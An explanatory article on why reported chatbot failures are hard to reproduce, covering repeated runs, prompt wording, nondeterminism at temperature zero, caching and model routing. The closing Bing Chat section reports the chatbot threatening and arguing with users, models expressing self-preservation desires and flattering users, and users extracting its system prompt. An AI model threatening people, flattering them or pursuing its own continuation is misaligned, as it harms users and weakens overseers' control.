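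All these figures apply only if the runs are independent, each starts in a fresh conversation, and the system stays the same throughout. If a server stores a response and returns it for every later request, ten requests provide no more information than one.

### The car wash test

Wunderlich's test of 53 models shows how the results change when the number of runs goes from one to ten. Every model received the same question, about a car wash 50 metres away, with no system prompt. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a reasoning field, and all other settings stayed at the provider's defaults.

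In the single run, 11 models chose "drive", the correct answer. These were three of Google's eight models, two of xAI's four, two of Perplexity's three, one of Anthropic's nine, one of OpenAI's 12, and one each from Moonshot AI and Zhipu. None of the ten models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and MiniMax was correct. The ten-run results are below, with Wilson intervals added.

| Correct runs | Models | 95% interval |
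|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 72–100% |
| 8 of 10 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning | 49–94% |
| 7 of 10 | GPT-5 | 40–89% |
| 6 of 10 | GLM-4.7 | 31–83% |
| 5 of 10 | Kimi K2.5 | 24–76% |
| 4 of 10 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 Flash, Sonar Pro | 17–69% |
| 2 of 10 | Gemini 2.5 Pro EU, MiniMax M2.1, Kimi K2 Thinking | 6–51% |
| 1 of 10 | DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 2–40% |
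| 0 of 10 | 33 others, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, every other Claude model and all Llama and Mistral models | 0–28% |

The models were about as accurate over ten runs as in the single run. In the single run, 11 of the 53 models (21%) answered correctly, and over ten runs the scores in the table add up to 106 correct answers out of 530 (20%). Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" with ten runs because only five models were always right, but the number fell from 11 to five because ten correct answers in a row is a stricter standard than one. The single run gave a good estimate of the group's overall accuracy but was a poor guide to which models were reliable.

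A model that answers correctly 10% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of scoring zero in ten runs. Some of the 33 models that scored zero may therefore be able to answer correctly, though Wunderlich describes the right answer as inaccessible to them.

Opper had the company Rapidata put the same question and two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich states that people beat 48 of the 53 models, but the published scores put the number at 46. Even 46 is too precise, because GPT-5's seven out of ten cannot be distinguished from 71.5%, and neither can the eight out of ten of GLM-5 and Grok-4-1 Reasoning. Only the five perfect scores have an interval that lies above the human figure, and its lower end is less than one percentage point above that figure.

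The two percentages also measure different things. GPT-5's 70% describes how often one model answers "drive" when asked repeatedly. The human figure of 71.5% could come from 7,150 people who would always say "drive" and 2,850 who would always say "walk". Some participants may also have clicked without reading, but this is unlikely to explain all the "walk" answers. If everyone who read the question chose "drive", 57% of participants would have had to click at random to bring the figure down to 71.5%.

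The test has several weaknesses:

- The forced choice prevents a model from asking where the car is or giving a conditional answer, as it could in a chat app. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which makes sense only if the car is already there. Most wrong answers, however, simply argued that 50 metres is a short walk.
- The required reasoning field may change the answer. A model that has to write its reasoning first gets a chance to notice the problem, while one that answers first can only justify its choice. Wunderlich does not specify the order.
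- Scoring only the final choice rewards bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro chose "drive" on the single run because walking burns calories and food production causes pollution.
- Default settings differ between models. According to a user's table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, GPT-5.2 defaults to a reasoning effort of "none", so its score of zero may say little about the same model when it reasons.
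- Opper sells access to these models, and the article goes on to recommend its own product for adding context as a remedy. High failure rates are good advertising for that. On the other hand, Opper published the data from every run, so readers can check the counts.

The most important weakness for anyone who wants to generalize is that Wunderlich used only one wording.

### The same question in chat apps

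Christopher Horrocks tested a similar question in the chat apps themselves. He told each chatbot that his car was dirty and that the car wash was 100 feet away, then asked whether to walk or drive. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) reports 89 runs across 12 model families between March 22 and May 3, 2026. According to his methodology page, *The Carwash Test*, he opened a new chat each time, sent the question once, counted the first response and deleted the chat. He sorted correct answers by how long-winded they were.

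Of Horrocks's 89 responses, 34 (38%) were wrong, compared with 79% in Wunderlich's single-run test. The tests differed in too many ways to show that chat apps answer this question better than APIs. Horrocks used different wording and a different mix of models, ran many of them with extra thinking turned on, and allowed free-form answers. He recorded no correct answer for a Mistral model that asked four clarifying questions and never chose, whereas Wunderlich's format would have forced it to choose.

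In Horrocks's May tests, 21 of 51 responses were still wrong, which contradicts a prediction that the question would stop working. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, said people could no longer reproduce the failure because the models had learned the answer from Reddit. She may be right about particular models, and Horrocks raises the same possibility for Claude. All three Claude models he tested with automatic thinking mode passed.

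Horrocks draws some conclusions that single runs cannot support. DeepSeek R1 with thinking enabled failed in April and passed in May, from which he concludes that DeepSeek had updated the model. But an unchanged model that fails half the time would fail and then pass in a quarter of such pairs. Mistral's app gave correct answers in two of three modes in March and in none of three in May. Mistral had replaced Mistral 3 with Medium 3.5, but it's less clear that the new model was worse at the question. If two correct answers were distributed at random among the six runs, both would fall in March 20% of the time. The methodology page more cautiously describes each test as a snapshot and counts variation within a system as part of what the test reveals.

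A pattern across many runs is harder to dismiss than a single response. With thinking turned off, ChatGPT gave Horrocks the same wrong answer, word for word, under four model names from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, and again on a new account. Random sampling from four different models would hardly ever produce identical sentences, so he infers that the app was using one shared path for all four. Whatever the cause, the four responses should count as roughly one observation. They are good evidence that this configuration fails repeatedly, but not that four separate models do.

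GPT-5.2 with thinking off then got the question right in Microsoft Copilot. Horrocks attributes this to Copilot's different set-up, but he had also changed the prompt. He had added an instruction to answer "using only your own reasoning" to stop Copilot from searching files and the web, and that phrase could have prompted the model to think about the problem. Because he made both changes at once and ran the test only once, we can't tell which change, if either, affected the answer.

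### An audit of three chatbots in 2023

An older audit, *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), measured how much answers varied in Perplexity, Google Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat in October 2023. The researchers wrote 28 questions about false claims that the Russian government had spread about its war in Ukraine, such as whether Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas region. Four people each asked all three chatbots every question, which produced 336 responses.

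The team tried to remove every difference except chance. Each person opened a new chat for each question, used the same university network and asked at around the same time. Coders then compared every response with an answer that experts had agreed on and marked it as true, partly true, false or no response. Two coders separately marked a sample and agreed well (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

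For each pair of people using the same chatbot, Makhortykh and colleagues calculated the share of the 28 questions on which the chatbot's answers had received different marks. The share ranged from 3% (one question) for two people using Perplexity to 53% (15 questions) for two people using Bing Chat. On the genocide question, Bard rejected the claim for one person but treated it as a realistic possibility for another.

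The averages hid this variation. Bard's responses fully matched the experts' answers 73% of the time, Perplexity's 64% and Bing Chat's 56%. Bard's 73% is an average over responses, and for many questions, whether Bard was right depended on who asked. The researchers think random sampling is the most likely explanation, though they could not rule out personalization. All three products also searched the web, so some answers may have changed because the chatbot found different pages.

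These figures are out of date because the models behind all three products are obsolete. Google has replaced Bard with Gemini, and Microsoft has replaced Bing Chat with Copilot. In the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, repeated runs of benchmark questions in the same chat app usually gave the same result, right or wrong. But many of those questions are either easy or too hard for a given model, so they leave less room for disagreement than questions about contested claims.

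Variation remains large in longer tasks. Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranks 13 AI agents on simulated airline customer service, with repeated runs of each task. Their scores for reaching the same outcome each time range from 0.31 to 0.77. The most accurate agent, with 83.1% accuracy, was also the most consistent, but accuracy and consistency do not always go together. One agent with 32.1% accuracy scored 0.69 for consistency, while another with 78.5% accuracy scored 0.50. An agent that fails the same tasks every time is consistent, and reports of those failures should be easy to reproduce.

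### Why repeated runs don't replace different wordings

Running one prompt a thousand times gives a precise failure rate for that prompt but little information about how the model handles the same problem worded differently. If a model always fails on half of all wordings and never fails on the rest, a tester who uses a single wording will measure a failure rate of either 0% or 100%, and more runs will only make the tester more confident in that misleading number.

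For less extreme cases, the error has two parts. If a tester picks m wordings at random and runs each one r times, the typical error in the average failure rate is

√(s²/m + v/(mr))

where s is the standard deviation of the failure rate between wordings and v is the average of p(1 − p) over the wordings. More runs per wording (a larger r) shrink only the second part.

Suppose the average failure rate is 30% and the rates of individual wordings have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so v is 0.17. A tester who runs one wording 100 times will typically misestimate the average by 20 points. Splitting the same 100 runs across 20 wordings, five runs each, reduces the typical error to about six points.

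There is good evidence that wording matters this much for some problems. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty. Reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary language models, but their results still fluctuated strongly between versions of the same problem.

Distance is an obvious thing to vary in the car wash question. The March 2026 version of Li and colleagues' paper measured how six models responded to changes in the distance and in the stated goal. The distance had between 8.7 and 38 times as much influence on the answer as the goal. As the distance changed, the preference for walking or driving followed an S-shaped curve that was roughly the same whatever the goal. A model of this kind would recommend driving to a car wash five kilometres away, but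 only because that is a long walk. A checker who tried only that distance would conclude that the original report was wrong.

Li and colleagues' later benchmark, CORE-100, runs each model seven times on each of 200 prompts, for a total of 1,400 runs per model. Seven runs are far too few to estimate the failure rate on any one prompt precisely, but the average over all 200 prompts is more precise.

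The best way to divide runs between repeating one question and asking different ones depends on the claim. To check whether a screenshot is plausible, a tester should repeat its exact wording, since even a small change could remove the failure. Testing the broader claim that a model ignores obvious practical constraints should involve many different questions, each run a few times.

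## Why identical requests differ with randomness turned off

Identical requests often produce different text even at temperature zero, where a model always takes the most likely token. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero on two models from 2024. The number of different responses was about 24% of the number of runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and about 9% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. At a temperature of 0.7 almost every response was new, so turning off sampling removes much of the variation but not all of it. The remaining variation comes largely from the way computers round numbers.

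### How rounding changes the text

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

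Language models commonly run in BF16, an even coarser number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The total is 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 otherwise. A model with billions of weights performs billions of additions for every token.

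The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, because a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores that work in parallel. With a large batch, each core can add up whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one long sum between several cores and combine their subtotals. In the calculator example, one core working from left to right gets 100, but two cores get 101 if one of them handles both 0.4s. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times, even though no text passes between users.

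This usually doesn't change the text, because one token is far more probable than the rest. But Yuan and colleagues show a case where two tokens were nearly tied. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word. The gap in the first run corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the two tokens' scores. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in a score of that size would be enough to close the gap.

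Once two runs differ by one word, they continue from different texts. The responses may then say the same thing in different words or reach different conclusions.

### The Thinking Machines Lab experiment

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested how much of this variation comes from batches. Its paper *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. The temperature was zero and each response was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time.

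All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, and a fact-checker would treat them as the same answer. The other versions arose from differences later in the responses.

The lab then replaced the routines that add up long sums with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. In one step, for example, the usual software chooses the number of parts based on the load, and might divide 1,000 items into four parts of 250. The new version always uses parts of 256, which leaves a last part of 232. With these routines, all 1,000 responses were identical. This is strong evidence that the changing order caused the differences, because the lab kept the same model and prompt and the GPU still worked in parallel.

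Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. But when it calculated one row alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed. A server would therefore repeat its output if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no individual user can arrange this on a shared service. Many engineers had instead blamed GPU cores for finishing in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of addition from run to run if each core adds its result to a running total as soon as it is ready. Thinking Machines Lab says text-generation software hardly ever adds numbers that way.

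The lab quotes Yuan and colleagues' paper as an example of the older explanation. The paper's measurements don't depend on that explanation, because the researchers deliberately changed the batch size and hardware between runs.

### The cost in speed

Software that always adds numbers in the same order can't use some of the fastest methods. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short responses from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds and the first batch-invariant version took 55. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software. The lab had made little effort to optimize the batch-invariant software.

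Operators can now turn on batch invariance in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models (vLLM, *batch invariance*; LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). These repeatable modes are slower, and Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that they took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs repeatable output can cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, which may be why operators mostly reserve such modes for debugging and verification.

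Both papers promote faster alternatives, so their measurements may show the existing modes at their slowest. Results from the newer methods suggest that the slowdown will shrink. Detent took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings, and *BlockLock* (2026) reports a slowdown of 5.4% to 6.9% from keeping the shape of the batch fixed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built batch-invariant routines for training and running its models, with minimal loss of speed.

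Batch invariance doesn't remove every difference. Large models often run across several GPUs, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) points out that changing the number of GPUs can change the output even with batch-invariant routines. A provider that sends identical requests to servers with different numbers of GPUs may therefore return different texts. Small fluctuations are visible on hosted models that disclose token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that when GPT-4.1 was repeatedly sent only the letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities varied between requests.

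### Numerical precision and hardware

Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware can change a model's answers. They tested four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, two of which reason at length before answering. Each model ran at temperature zero on 12 set-ups combining two types of GPU (Nvidia's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran the tests in BF16, in the more precise 16-bit format FP16, and in the 32-bit format FP32.

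The table shows the results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. Each figure is a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger than the figure shown.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Response length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
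| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 0 | 119 tokens |

The reasoning models varied more because their responses are much longer, which gives them more chances to reach a near-tie, and because their two most likely tokens are often close in probability. In BF16, the Qwen-based reasoning model gave different responses on different set-ups for every AIME problem, diverging after 46 tokens on average. In FP32, its response to each problem was the same on every set-up.

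The 9.2 points amount to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point. Nearly all of its responses still differed somewhere, but most changes in wording did not affect the score.

FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16, which makes it unattractive for a busy service. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It was nearly as stable as FP32 and used 34% less memory. These tests used small models, none with more than 70 billion parameters.

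### When a small change matters

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran exam questions through four open-weight models, 50 times per configuration, on three kinds of Nvidia GPU and one from Huawei. They batched each question with other randomly chosen questions. For every token up to the point where the responses split, they recorded how much its probability varied between runs.

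Tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 hardly varied, while those roughly between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably. The softmax formula explains why. When only two tokens are in contention, a small change d in the difference between their scores changes a token's probability p by about

p(1 − p) × d

If d is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by about 2.5 percentage points, but one of 99% moves by only 0.1 points. The scores varied by similar amounts in both cases.

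The variation was about the same size for all four models and all four GPUs, and for versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues therefore think models differ in stability mainly because some are more confident or write shorter answers. A chatbot of any size that answers "walk" with near certainty will give the same answer again, while a long essay has many places where two runs could start to differ.

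Mid-range probabilities matter differently at different temperatures. At temperature zero, the chosen token changes only if another token becomes more likely, so a shift of a few points won't displace a token at 80%. At higher temperatures, the same shift changes how often sampling picks the token. Fu and colleagues consider this effect substantial, but it would be hard to notice when checking a user report. To distinguish a failure rate of 50% from one of 52.5%, a tester would need more than 6,000 runs of each.

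The two studies measured different things, although their findings on batch size seem to conflict. Fu and colleagues compared repeated runs on a single GPU and found more variation with larger batches. Yuan and colleagues compared different hardware at the same batch size, and found less variation when that batch size was larger.

### Differences without other users

Identical requests can get different answers even when a server handles them one at a time. Many servers use prefix caching, which means they save the intermediate results for a piece of text and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. This saves a lot of computation, especially for AI agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. But the server may have calculated the saved results one token at a time, whereas it would recalculate them many tokens at once. The two methods can add the same numbers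 in a different order, which can change the rounding and therefore the answer.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect in open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers sent every request alone, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. They gave the models 80 tasks that required several rounds of tool use, with about ten requests per task. With caching off, repeated runs matched in all 277,280 tokens and in the tokens' probabilities.

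They then compared runs with and without caching. For Qwen2.5-7B in a 16-bit format, 37.4% of the tasks went differently. When the team quantized the model to about four bits per weight, 82.5% did. On single maths questions, caching changed the text of 3.5% of responses at 16 bits and between 41.5% and 48% in the quantized versions.

Quantized models went differently on more tasks mainly because caching changed their token scores much more than it changed those of the 16-bit models. Near-ties became only slightly more common. To check this, the researchers converted the four-bit weights back into a 16-bit file, which kept the coarser weights but used the ordinary 16-bit calculations. The share of tasks that went differently fell to 33.4%, close to the original 16-bit level. The increase therefore came mainly from the arithmetic used to run the quantized model, and another program might behave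 differently.

Earlier requests to the server affected the responses too. llama.cpp, a program many people use to run models on their own computers, also stores whole conversations by default. When the team ran the 80 tasks twice with caching on, 31 went differently the second time. With the conversation store turned off, only one did. When the team restored the cache to the same state before each request, the responses repeated exactly. A failure may therefore disappear on a second attempt because the first attempt changed what the server had stored.

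The text often changed, but the answers rarely did. In 1,300 comparisons on maths questions, caching changed 20 answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Thirteen were right only with caching and seven only without it, so there was no detectable difference in overall accuracy.

The study also recorded how far ahead the leading token was when the text split. In the four-bit model, caching changed the token at 14 of 33 positions where the lead was between 0.03 and 0.1 on the score scale, four of 629 where it was between 1 and 3, and none of 8,038 where it was above 3. In Li and colleagues' car wash test, every model that preferred "walk" had an average lead of at least 2.2 on the same scale, so changes of this size would very rarely change its answer to "drive". The caching results came from small models on a consumer GPU, so the rates may not apply to commercial chatbots.

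### What a random seed fixes

Some programs and APIs let the user set a random seed, the starting value from which a formula produces the numbers used for sampling. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers, so the sampled text is repeatable if the model, software and calculations also stay the same.

At temperature zero a seed makes no difference, because the software doesn't draw a random number to choose the token. At higher temperatures the seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. Suppose the software picks "know" whenever the draw is below that word's probability, and the seed produces a draw of 0.48. Yuan and colleagues recorded a probability of 0.4975 for "know" in one run and 0.4664 in another, so the software would pick "know" in the former and a different word in the latter.

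*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists other things that a seed doesn't control, including the model version, the server that receives the request, the documents and memory added to the prompt, and the content of live web pages. Two testers who report the same seed may therefore have run different tests. They also need the same sampling software, since another program may generate different random numbers from the same seed.

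### What to compare instead

A hosted service will rarely reproduce the exact text, even at temperature zero, unless the answer is very short, so a checker still has to compare the reported behaviour and how often it occurs. The behaviour is often much more stable than the wording. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests. The result of one run agreed with the overall result of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. If the test had required identical text, many consistent refusals would probably have counted as failures to reproduce.

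A checker also needs to know that the service used temperature zero before attributing a difference to rounding. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a test on June 17, 2026, in which DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was sent the same problem twice with the temperature set to zero. Both answers were correct, but the explanations differed. DeepSeek's documentation states that the setting has no effect on its reasoning model, so ordinary sampling could account for the difference.

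Testing at temperature zero can also hide the failure a user reported. If a model has a 60% chance of beginning a correct answer and a 40% chance of beginning a wrong one, it will almost always give the correct one at temperature zero, while two in five users of an app with a temperature of 1 will see the error. A hundred runs at temperature zero would mostly repeat the same answer and reveal little about how often those users see the error. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a normal temperature, repeating the test and reporting the average with its margin of error. This suits user reports better because the original user was probably not using temperature zero.

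A checker can reasonably expect to reproduce the exact text only when they control the machine. Someone who runs an open-weight model locally can send requests one at a time with caching off, and record the GPU, the program and its version, the number format and the settings. Another person who copies this set-up should then get the same text. If they don't, one of those details probably differs.

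## Model size, reasoning effort and automatic routing

Someone who repeats a reported prompt in the same app may get an answer from a different model, or from the same model using a different amount of reasoning. The app may not show either change, and either can affect the failure rate far more than rounding does.

### Parameters and model families

Engineers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, which is another name for its weights. Developers of open-weight models tend to put this number in the name. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, has about 8 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' parameter counts, and users can tell from a label such as "mini" only that a larger version exists. A model family is a group of models that one developer trains in a similar way, often in several sizes.

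Small models are much cheaper to run. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes of memory and one with 70 billion needs 140. The smaller model fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, while the larger one needs at least two. Most models use every parameter for every token, so the larger one also needs about nine times as much computation. This is why many public demos run small models and companies often give them to users who pay little or nothing.

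Two people who report on "ChatGPT Voice" in the same week can be using different models, for example, because the model depends on their plan. Free accounts get the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini by default, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI moved subscribers on its cheap Go plan to the mini model too, while the more expensive Plus plan kept the full one, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések* (2026).

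### How failures change with size

Larger models usually make fewer mistakes than smaller ones in the same family. But some failures become more common as models grow, and others increase up to a certain size and then decrease.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, tested two sizes of Granite 3.1, an open-weight model family from IBM, their employer. They asked each model every question ten times. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, and MedQA, a medical test with five. The table shows results at a temperature of 0.3. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruct model has had further training in following instructions. "Consistently wrong" means the model chose the same wrong option at least nine times out of ten.

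| Test and type of model | Wrong answers, 2B | Wrong answers, 8B | Consistently wrong, 2B | Consistently wrong, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, base | 53.5% | 42.5% | 7% of questions | 18% of questions |
| Medicine, base | 72.9% | 65.1% | 39% | 29% |
| Medicine, instruct | 70.4% | 56.7% | 53% | 44% |

The larger Granite model gave fewer wrong answers in all three comparisons. On general knowledge, however, it was consistently wrong on more questions, because the small base model answered consistently on only about a quarter of them, compared with 63% for the larger model. Pinhanez and colleagues treated the small model as an outlier, so this reversal is weak evidence about other model families. It does show that which model looks better can depend on whether a tester counts every wrong answer or only errors that others can easily reproduce.

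The best-known case of a failure that increased with model size comes from TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The larger models of the time were generally less truthful, and one with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than one with 125 million from the same family. The larger models had learned more from human writing, including the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Part of the difference came from the scoring rule, which counted vague or uninformative answers as truthful. All these models are obsolete, and newer ones may have been trained on the questions.

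The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest held in 2022 and 2023, collected 11 tasks on which larger models did worse. Google researchers then tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on these tasks. Performance still declined with size on only four tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and improved on the remaining one.

In one task, a model had to judge whether a person was right to take a bet that they happened to win, such as one with a 90% chance of losing $50 and a 10% chance of winning $5. A very small model answers more or less at random. A somewhat larger one wrongly approves of the bet because the person won, while a still larger one correctly answers that it was a bad bet. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had overcome this failure. A tester who had compared only the two smaller models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse.

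Testing a larger or smaller model from the same family as the reported one is therefore a poor way to check a report. In Wunderlich's car wash test, for instance, the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite answered correctly in ten out of ten tries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only four.

### Consistency in small models

Errors from small models may be harder to reproduce, because the models often change their answers. Pinhanez and colleagues measured this in 23 small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and three medium-sized ones, which they described as having 50 to 80 billion. They limited most responses to three tokens, enough to give the letter of an answer but not any reasoning. They counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times out of ten, whether or not it was right.

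The table shows the share of general-knowledge questions that six of the models answered consistently.

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |

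Average scores did not show this instability. At temperature 1, Llama 3 8B was consistent on only 11% of questions. It got different questions wrong in each of the ten repetitions, but its overall accuracy barely changed (a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points).

The same data show roughly how many errors another person could reproduce. At temperature 1, Llama 3.3 70B gave wrong answers 19.5% of the time and was consistently wrong on 16% of the questions, so roughly four in five of its errors came from questions it got wrong almost every time. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave wrong answers 38.4% of the time but was consistently wrong on only 7% of the questions, so fewer than one in five of its errors were of this kind. If someone posts a wrong answer from the smaller model, a second person who tries the question once has a good chance of getting a different answer.

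Size is probably not the only reason for the gap. The two versions of Llama 3 8B have the same number of parameters, but the instruct version was far more consistent. Mixtral, the most consistent of the six, uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token. Pinhanez and colleagues point out that larger models are more likely to have seen the test questions during training, which would make them look more consistent than they are on new questions. Three medium-sized models are also too few to show at what size answers become stable.

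Small models can be very consistent on some material. A version of Llama 3 8B with extra medical training gave consistent answers to 96% of the MedQA questions at a temperature of 0.3, though about a quarter of those consistent answers were wrong.

### AI Dungeon in 2020

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story. In the summer of 2020, its developer announced Dragon, a version for premium users based on OpenAI's new GPT-3. Few people had access to OpenAI's API at the time, so many others used the game to find out what GPT-3 could do and posted the results.

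The game's developer, Nick Walton, warned on Twitter that this was a poor test (nickwalton00, 2020). He explained that GPT-2 generated the first text after any custom prompt, to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API, and GPT-3 generated everything after that. GPT-2 had at most 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3.

This rule affected people testing the model much more than ordinary players, because many testers would write their question as a custom prompt and read the first reply. One player asked a character which of two buttons to press to avoid killing people. When he built up the conversation turn by turn, the character chose the safe button in seven of ten replies. When he pasted in the same conversation as a single prompt, it chose the safe button in only one, after first naming the wrong one. He concluded that the AI's answer depended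 on how the conversation had been built up. Walton's simpler explanation is that the pasted conversation would have gone to GPT-2.

The player collected ten replies under each condition and saw a real difference, but he thought of the product that produced both sets as GPT-3. Repeating the test could not have exposed this mistake, because anyone who copied his method would have got poor replies under the same condition.

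Even the later replies were not typical of GPT-3. Walton told other users that the company had trained the model further on text adventures, blocked certain tokens, cut off unfinished sentences and given the model only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story. He defended the substitution by saying it affected very few requests. That was true across the whole game, but a large share of the posts about GPT-3's abilities may have come from those requests. After one customer complained that he had bought the premium version to get GPT-3, Walton agreed to add a notice about the exception.

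### Bing Chat in 2023

Observers suspected that Bing Chat's undisclosed model was larger than expected. When the chatbot launched in February 2023, Microsoft described the model only as a "next-generation" OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT. Users soon posted screenshots of the chatbot arguing with and threatening people.

The writer Gwern Branwen proposed an explanation in the comments on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a LessWrong forum post that collected such screenshots. He suggested that the model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that its makers had skipped the human-feedback training that made ChatGPT polite. One of his reasons was that Bing Chat seemed too clever for an older model with a search engine attached. In one screenshot it apparently solved an encoded riddle that he would have expected ChatGPT to get wrong.

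Another commenter replied that ChatGPT could also solve such riddles, but less reliably. It sometimes decoded "celebrities" as "celeries" and then listed three of them. A single success therefore couldn't show whether a model solved these riddles usually or only occasionally. Branwen also passed on an anonymous tip that the model was not GPT-4. Some users had extracted what looked like Bing Chat's system prompt, but he gave it little weight because a model that called itself GPT-4 might be making the same guess as everyone else.

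Commenters also compared Bing Chat's behaviour with known effects of model size, but the evidence conflicted. Anthropic had reported that larger models more often expressed a desire for self-preservation, which seemed to fit Bing Chat's threats. But the same research found that larger models were more inclined to flatter the user, and Bing Chat was notorious for quarrelling. One commenter tried to reproduce the flattery result on OpenAI's models and found it in some models with additional training but in none of the base models.

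Microsoft confirmed on March 14, 2023 that Bing Chat ran on a version of GPT-4 customized for search, as Neowin's *Yes, Microsoft's Bing Chat is already using OpenAI's GPT-4* (2023) reported. Branwen had named the model correctly, but the announcement did not give its size, and his claim about the missing training was still an inference from the chatbot's behaviour and scraps of information from Microsoft.

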